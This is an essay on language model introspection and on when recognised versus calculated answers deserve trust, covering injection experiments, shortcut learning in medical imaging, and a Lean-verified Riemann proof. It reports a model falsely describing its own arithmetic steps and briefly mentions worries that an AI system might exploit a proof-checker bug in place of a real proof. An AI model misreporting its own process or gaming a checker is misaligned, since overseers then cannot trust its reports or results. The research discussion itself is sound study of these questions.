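A disturbance inside a language model can be easy to detect even when the model cannot report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a simple probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the main training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The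 probe also did better than chance (37.2%) on an untrained network with random weights.

So the model had the information long before it could report it, and having information is not the same as recognising anything. Once the model could answer, it recognised which sentence the researchers had disturbed, in the modest sense that it was usually right and not by luck. But it only had to read one conspicuous trace, which is much less than inspecting its own workings. When the researchers disturbed a later layer instead, the same trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

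### Reporting a learned preference

Injected ideas are artificial, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary report in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a language model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training examples included the choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how much each attribute mattered.

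Early in training, the model's choices already matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to give reports. It couldn't infer its preferences from earlier choices, because the conversation contained none, or from common sense, because the weights were random.

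Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The overlap was larger in models that reported accurately (0.34 on their scale) than in those that didn't (0.08). This is some of the best evidence that a model's report about itself can depend on what it describes. I think the later model recognises, in the success sense, what it prefers on a character's behalf. We don't know whether it does so by recognition in the process sense. A preference stored in the weights is also a lasting condition, unlike doubt about a particular answer.

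### "I recognise my state, I don't compute it"

Suppose a chatbot that has just written "I'm unsure" adds, "I recognise my state, I don't compute it." Taken literally, the second half is false, because every token the chatbot writes comes from a forward pass, which is computation on all the main accounts of computation. The sentence could still be true if "compute" means "work out step by step".

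For that reading to be true, the chatbot must be in the state it reports, and the report must depend on that state rather than on the text so far or what people usually say. It must do so reliably enough that the report isn't right by luck. The route from the state to the report must also be something like the familiarity signal for names, with no derivation in between. A neural network could meet each of these conditions, and the models in some of the experiments come close to meeting several at once.

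Even if the sentence were true, the chatbot might not have written it because it was true. The sentence describes a process, whereas the injection experiments test whether a model can report that an idea is present. Claude falsely claimed to have carried the 1 in 36 + 59, so a model's account of its own process can be wrong. A better test would use two sets of problems, one that a model answers from memory and one that it works out, with interventions to confirm which is which. If the model reported recognising the answers in the first set and calculating those in the second, even when the problems looked equally hard, its reports about its methods would deserve some trust.

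A system's report about its own state is stronger evidence if the system makes it much more often when it is true than when it is false. If a chatbot would say that it recognises its state 90% of the time whether or not it does, we learn nothing when it says so. Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named an injected idea in about 20% of the trials that had one. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which would happen only about 5% of the time if its false-alarm rate were 3%, so the rate is probably lower than that. Such a report is therefore probably at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. For Gemma before chat training, the two rates were about equal, so its reports were worthless as evidence.

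### What the sentence says about experience

The chatbot's sentence is even weaker evidence that it *experiences* its state. Researchers know when they have injected an idea, so they can count hits and false alarms. But they have no independent way to tell when a chatbot is having an experience, so they can't check how often its reports of experience are right. Lindsey warns that most of what Claude said about injected ideas, such as how they "felt", may be embellishment.

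What a chatbot says about its inner life also depends heavily on its training and its prompt. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate nearly sixfold. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that normally denied any injection, although its internal activity showed clear signs of one. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A chatbot's denial of inner states is therefore poor evidence too.

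On some theories of consciousness, the experiments would count for more than the chatbot's words. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that a conscious machine would need to make selected information available for flexible use throughout the system, and to gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning. They think something like the first of these has emerged in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. On other theories, a machine could do all this without experiencing anything, in which case it would not recognise its state in any sense that requires awareness.

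## Does it matter for trust whether an answer was recognised or calculated?

Doctors who use a network to label tumours need to know when to believe it, even if they never settle whether it is aware of anything. Many people would trust a calculated answer more than a recognised one, because someone can check the steps of a calculation. Others would trust an experienced doctor's first impression over any formula. Psychologists have long disagreed about this, and their findings about human intuition apply fairly well to trained networks.

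### When a first impression deserves trust

Gary Klein came away from his research on fire commanders impressed by expert intuition, but Daniel Kahneman had good reason to distrust it. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that such predictions were almost worthless, but he went on feeling certain.

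Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence and found that they agreed about most of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Simon's view that intuition is recognition and give two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that indicate the answer, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A share trader fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already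 reflect it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fail the second, because they have never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. About half the students at some of the best American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. The wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a right one would, and many people don't check it.

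The first condition applies directly to neural networks. A network can learn to find tumours in lung scans because the scans contain signs of them, but it can't learn to predict a share's future price from information that doesn't contain it. Networks seem to meet the second condition better than people do, because they can practise on more labelled examples than a doctor sees in a career. However, training teaches a network to use whatever predicts the labels in those examples, which may not be what the engineers intended.

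Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had the same problem. He often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they did fall ill, because his unwashed hands infected them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such an environment *wicked*, because experience in it teaches the wrong lesson. The physician had plenty of practice and an excellent record, but no skill at spotting typhoid.

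A network's confidence is easier to check than a person's. Networks that classify images usually give a probability, so testers can see whether about 90% of the scans given a 90% probability show the disease. But passing this check in one hospital doesn't guarantee passing it in another. If 34% of patients in the first hospital have pneumonia and 1% in the second, a scan that should get a probability of 90% in the first should get only about 15% in the second, even if the two images are identical, because a much larger share of the second hospital's suspicious scans come from people without pneumonia. Language models can be overconfident for a different reason, as when Claude invented an answer because a name was familiar.

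### Networks that learned the wrong cue

The figures of 34% and 1% are close to those in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

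The performance measure is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect network would achieve 1. The table shows how the networks did on scans they had not trained on.

| Trained on scans from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
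| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's scans separately. Because most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would score 0.861 on the mixture. The network could have learned a similar rule, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained could tell which of the two hospitals a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

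The network trained on both hospitals had also learned something about pneumonia itself, since it scored 0.815 in Indiana, where distinguishing the other two hospitals didn't help. That score is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then changed how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training scans while keeping the number of scans from the two hospitals equal. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one hospital as in the other, the network did better on new scans from those two hospitals than when the rates were equal, but the improvement didn't carry over to scans from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, and not just that it could have.

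Other networks have had similar problems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from new hospitals. Networks trained on scans from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such scans to contain fewer misleading cues. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so a network that relies on them finds patients who are already being treated. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes a network that appeared to predict hip fractures, but its performance collapsed when researchers balanced the fracture and non-fracture groups for patients' other characteristics and how hospitals had handled them.

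### Removing the wrong cue

Researchers first have to find out whether a network uses a suspicious cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's diagnosis may not depend on the hospital even if the hospital can be identified from the network's internal numbers. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the cue while keeping the patient the same, for example by comparing images of one tissue sample from two scanners. Researchers who study how language models add draw the same distinction between probes, which detect information in a network, and interventions, which test whether the network uses it.

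The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training examples. Suppose one hospital supplies 300 scans with pneumonia and 700 without, and another supplies 10 with and 990 without. If the network trains on each of those 10 scans about 42 times, pneumonia becomes equally common in the training data from both hospitals, so the hospital no longer helps to predict it. But the network then trains on the same ten patients repeatedly and may learn their peculiarities.

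A more elaborate remedy, called *disentanglement*, divides the network's internal numbers into two groups. One group is used to predict the disease and the other to predict the misleading factor, such as the patient's sex, and training penalises any statistical connection between the two groups. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Combining disentanglement with rebalancing worked best.

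*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes correcting the network's scores instead of its internal numbers. A misleading cue is useful to a network because the disease is much more common in one group than in another. Adjusting the scores as if the disease were equally common in every group removes much of this benefit, and engineers can do it without changing the large pretrained network that processes the images. Such networks need fewer examples and perform better overall than earlier ones, but they still pick up misleading cues.

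These remedies work best when somebody already suspects a particular cue and has recorded it for each patient, because nobody can rebalance scans for a scanner mark they haven't noticed. Removing everything about the hospital can also go too far. A hospital that receives the most serious cases has sicker patients, so a cue that identifies the hospital is evidence about the patient there, but it becomes misleading when the network is used elsewhere.

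### What a clean record supports

A hospital could test the network without considering how it works. Suppose testers pick 3,000 scans at random from those the network will have to label, and it labels every one correctly. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make the chance smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

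If a network makes no mistakes in testing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on its error rate. For example, 300 scans without a mistake support an error rate below 1%. Showing that the network makes fewer than one mistake in a million would take about three million scans without a mistake.

Even after 3,000 correct answers, a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year could still get up to 100 wrong labels. The record is also much weaker evidence about small groups of patients. If 30 of the 3,000 scans came from children, the testers can conclude only that the error rate for children is below about 10%. Kahneman and Klein found that expertise is usually uneven, and call it *fractionated*. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking accounts and bad at spotting fraud, and an average over both tasks would not show the difference.

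This arithmetic is the same for recognition and calculation. Its weak point is the assumption that the tests resemble the cases the system will meet. The addition procedure that an AI agent wrote into small language models also made no errors on 3,000 random sums, but someone who knew how carrying works could write a sum that it might get wrong. Likewise, Go programs won many games but were still vulnerable to opponents who built ring-shaped groups.

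Knowing how a system works can justify trusting it well beyond the tested cases. For example, Mohsenvand could check every input the column adder can receive, which covers sums of any length. Nobody could do the same for a network that labels lung scans, because there is no known set of parts and rules for combining them that would produce every possible lung. Its engineers have to test it on a sample of scans, and test it on a new sample when the hospital buys a new scanner.

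### Fifty steps in a row

A calculation can go wrong at any step. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. To get the whole calculation right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

Other people or programs can check the steps of a calculation without having to trust whoever did it. If a calculation has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, a checker that finds and corrects nine out of ten errors raises the chance that all the steps are right to about 95%. Checking is useful even when a language model's written steps aren't the ones that produced its answer, because correct steps that lead to the answer support it however the model reached it.

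Sometimes an answer can be checked without repeating the steps. An old method for multiplication is to add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. To check that 347 × 86 is 29,842, add the digits of 347 and 86, which both give 14 and then 5. Multiplying 5 by 5 gives 25, which reduces to 7. The digits of 29,842 also add up to 25, so the product passes. A random wrong answer would pass about one time in nine.

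But the check would not catch the mistake if a model sent 374 × 86 to the calculator instead of 347 × 86. The calculator would multiply correctly, and the product, 32,164, would also reduce to 7 because 374 has the same digits as 347.

A calculation can also start from a wrong measurement or a false assumption. The program that works out how fast a tumour is growing found a doubling time of 90 days when the volume rose from 100 to 400 cubic millimetres in 180 days. A roughly spherical tumour of 400 cubic millimetres is about 9.1 millimetres across. If this one was really only 8.1 millimetres across, its volume was about 278 cubic millimetres and the doubling time was about 120 days. The formula also assumes that the tumour grew at a steady rate. Checking the program's arithmetic would not reveal a wrong measurement or uneven growth.

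Formulas have nevertheless done well against experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements alone. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably in large part because they weighed the test results in the same way every time. A neural network normally has the same advantage, since it gives the same scan the same score each time. Consistency is therefore a reason to trust machines over people in some tasks, but not a reason to trust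 calculation over recognition.

### Is reliability enough?

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can justifiably trust a computer's results without being able to follow how it produced them, if the process gives right results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about scientific simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to go through. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process *epistemically opaque*, meaning that a person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result.

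They suggest several kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations, test whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, look at the track record of similar programs, and draw on experts' knowledge. Some of this is evidence about how the program works, so their view is less opposed to examining its workings than it may sound, though it doesn't require anyone to follow every step.

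Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps with bipolar disorder, but trials showed that both drugs help. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had plausible explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should insist on careful tests of a program's accuracy for a specific use, and should not give up accuracy to get a program they can understand.

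Wrong cues don't necessarily refute London's view, because researchers found many of them through better testing. Zech and colleagues learned that the network's score of 0.931 was misleading by testing it within each hospital and at a third one. London could say that the earlier tests were too narrow, and that the solution is wider testing rather than explanations.

Kathleen Creel has argued that we need to see how a system reaches its results. In 2020 she distinguished three things scientists may want to know: which algorithm the whole system follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened in one particular run, with the actual data and hardware. Without knowing these, scientists may mistake a flaw in the program or the data for a discovery. Similarly, a doctor who gets a surprising label for a scan might want to know whether networks of this kind respond to scanner marks, and whether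 this scan has one.

An example from the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, supports Creel's side best. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One program produced readable rules, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them.

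More tests on similar records would have confirmed the rule, even at other hospitals, if those hospitals also gave asthma patients extra care. The most accurate program was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule about asthma, or something equally dangerous that nobody could see.

A reliabilist can reply that the program was never reliable for the decision it was meant to support, and that a trial in which it made the decisions would have shown this. That is right, but the trial would have harmed patients, and reading the rule revealed the problem safely. So the example shows that understanding can sometimes reveal unreliability when testing would be too late or too dangerous, but not that understanding is valuable apart from reliability.

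### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have usually wanted more than reliability. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases, which a computer checked. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could *survey* this proof, meaning go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. He thought mathematicians who accepted it were relying on something like an experiment, since part of their evidence was that a machine had worked properly.

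Paul Teller replied the following year that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If so, a machine that checks proofs in another way changes mathematicians' methods without changing what a proof is. Tymoczko was still right that a belief based on a machine's output depends on facts about the machine, though a belief based on a page of one's own working also depends on facts about one's memory and eyesight.

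*"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) describes a more modest meaning of the term, which the philosopher Felix Mühlhölzer finds in Wittgenstein. In this sense, a proof is surveyable if people can easily reproduce it and can tell for certain whether a copy is the same proof, even if they don't understand it. It is hard to tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven at a glance, but easy to tell 10 from 11, so a better notation can make something surveyable. Turing's analysis of calculation also requires symbols that a person can take in at a glance, so calculating by hand starts with recognising the symbols.

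Wittgenstein also noted that somebody might do a multiplication twice to be sure, or ask another person to repeat it, but he doubted that twenty repetitions would make it more certain. He seems to be right about small multiplications, but for a proof that only machines can check, a twentieth check adds certainty if it could find a mistake that the first nineteen would miss.

### How the Riemann hypothesis was found and checked

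The question became pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof against fixed rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, includes Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and looked for a similar situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested that the length of one chain of constructions should be the square root of the length of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but then asked what else the length could have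 been. From outside, the suggestion resembles a grandmaster's move that nobody else considers but everyone accepts once they see it.

We don't know whether Claude recognised the right length from the problem's similarity to others, worked it out in steps, or did some of both. The correctness of the proof doesn't depend on this. The checks would have been the same wherever Alpöge had found the 17 million lines.

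Those checks are calculation in the strict sense, since the program applies the same rules to every step of every proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It gave four grounds:

1. The Riemann hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already examined the statement.
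2. Dozens of people had compiled the whole proof without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that what Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several programs had checked every step.

The first and third grounds matter because a perfect proof of the wrong statement is easy to mistake for success. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is never equal to *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is a natural number of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed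 Lean's checks could easily have thought so. As with the tumour program that had the wrong diameter, the error would lie outside the steps.

The fourth ground depends on the programs that check the steps. Lean's official checker is a small program called the *kernel*, and AI systems had found bugs in it that summer. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that relying on one piece of software is risky, so Lean's developers recommend using several checkers in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner had just created a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, but he had not seen one do so without being asked.

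According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur. The proof that con-leche is reliable also assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. So some trust is still needed, but it doesn't all have to be placed in one program.

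This gives an answer to Wittgenstein's question. Suppose each checker has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a faulty proof. Running the same checker 20 times leaves the risk at one in 1,000, because it will make the same mistake each time. Three checkers that fail independently would reduce the risk to one in a billion. Real checkers aren't fully independent, since they implement the same logic, but different people wrote them in different languages.

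Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic posted five days later, which six checkers accepted. Checking a proof is much quicker than finding one, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker went through the original proof in under 28 minutes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that for the proof to be wrong, all the checkers would have to contain unnoticed bugs at once.

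### Knowing that and knowing why

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think the proof still lacks something essential. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. They also value proofs because, in principle, anyone can check one without having to trust somebody else.

The argument about trust is the weaker part of De Toffoli and Duede's case. They accept that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialities, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Anybody with a large enough computer can repeat the Lean checks, and people with no connection to Anthropic wrote some of the checkers. A 900-page proof that three specialists have read does not seem to deserve more confidence than one checked this way.

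Their argument about understanding is stronger. Alpöge released no readable paper with the proof, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one would run to about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and had reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, but it did not yet give readable proofs of them.

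Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Knowing why would be useful, since they hope to apply the ideas in the proof to other problems. But even a perfect understanding of the proof would give them no better grounds for believing, doubting or using a theorem that has already been checked.

### Two systems with the same error rate

The Riemann proof is unusual because anyone can check it without knowing where it came from. Doctors can check a "tumour" label by taking a biopsy, but they won't do this for every patient. If they take biopsies only from patients the network labels "tumour", they will find its false alarms but may never learn about the tumours it missed. They therefore have to judge how reliable the process that produced the label is.

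Two equally reliable systems can need different checks. Suppose a hospital has one system that calculates and another that recognises, and each is wrong about one scan in 1,000. The calculating system makes random errors. Running it twice and comparing the answers will reveal nearly all of them, because both runs would be wrong about the same scan only once in a million scans. The recognising system is wrong whenever a scan has a certain mark. Running it again gives the same wrong label, so the hospital needs a different check, such as a network trained elsewhere or a doctor who ignores the mark.

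The way systems fail doesn't always match the difference between recognition and calculation. A program with the wrong formula makes the same mistake every time, while a language model that recognises an answer may give a different one on the next attempt. Still, knowing which process a system uses gives a doctor a reasonable first guess about where to look for errors. The obvious danger with recognition is a case that only looks like familiar ones, while with calculation it is a wrong input or assumption, or a slip in a long series of steps.

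Suppose a system that recognises and a system that calculates make the same mistakes on the same patients in every hospital, and their answers are equally easy to check. A doctor who cares only about whether the label is right then has no reason to prefer the one that calculates. So the process seems to matter for trust only because it affects how often the system is right, over what range of cases, and how easily somebody else can find a mistake.

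In practice, though, nobody knows those three things completely, and evidence about the process helps fill the gaps. For example, tracing Leela's dropped solutions through its layers showed that it plays too cautiously in positions that call for a sacrifice, which its rating alone would not have revealed. Such evidence matters most where tests are scarce or a failure would do serious harm, as with the pneumonia patients with asthma.

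People may also want reasons so that they can challenge a decision, not only to decide what to believe. If a hospital refuses a patient surgery because a formula calculates slow growth from two measurements of her tumour's volume, she can ask to see the measurements and argue that one is wrong. If the refusal is based on a network's score, she may have only the score to dispute. She could reasonably object to this even if the network is right more often than the formula.
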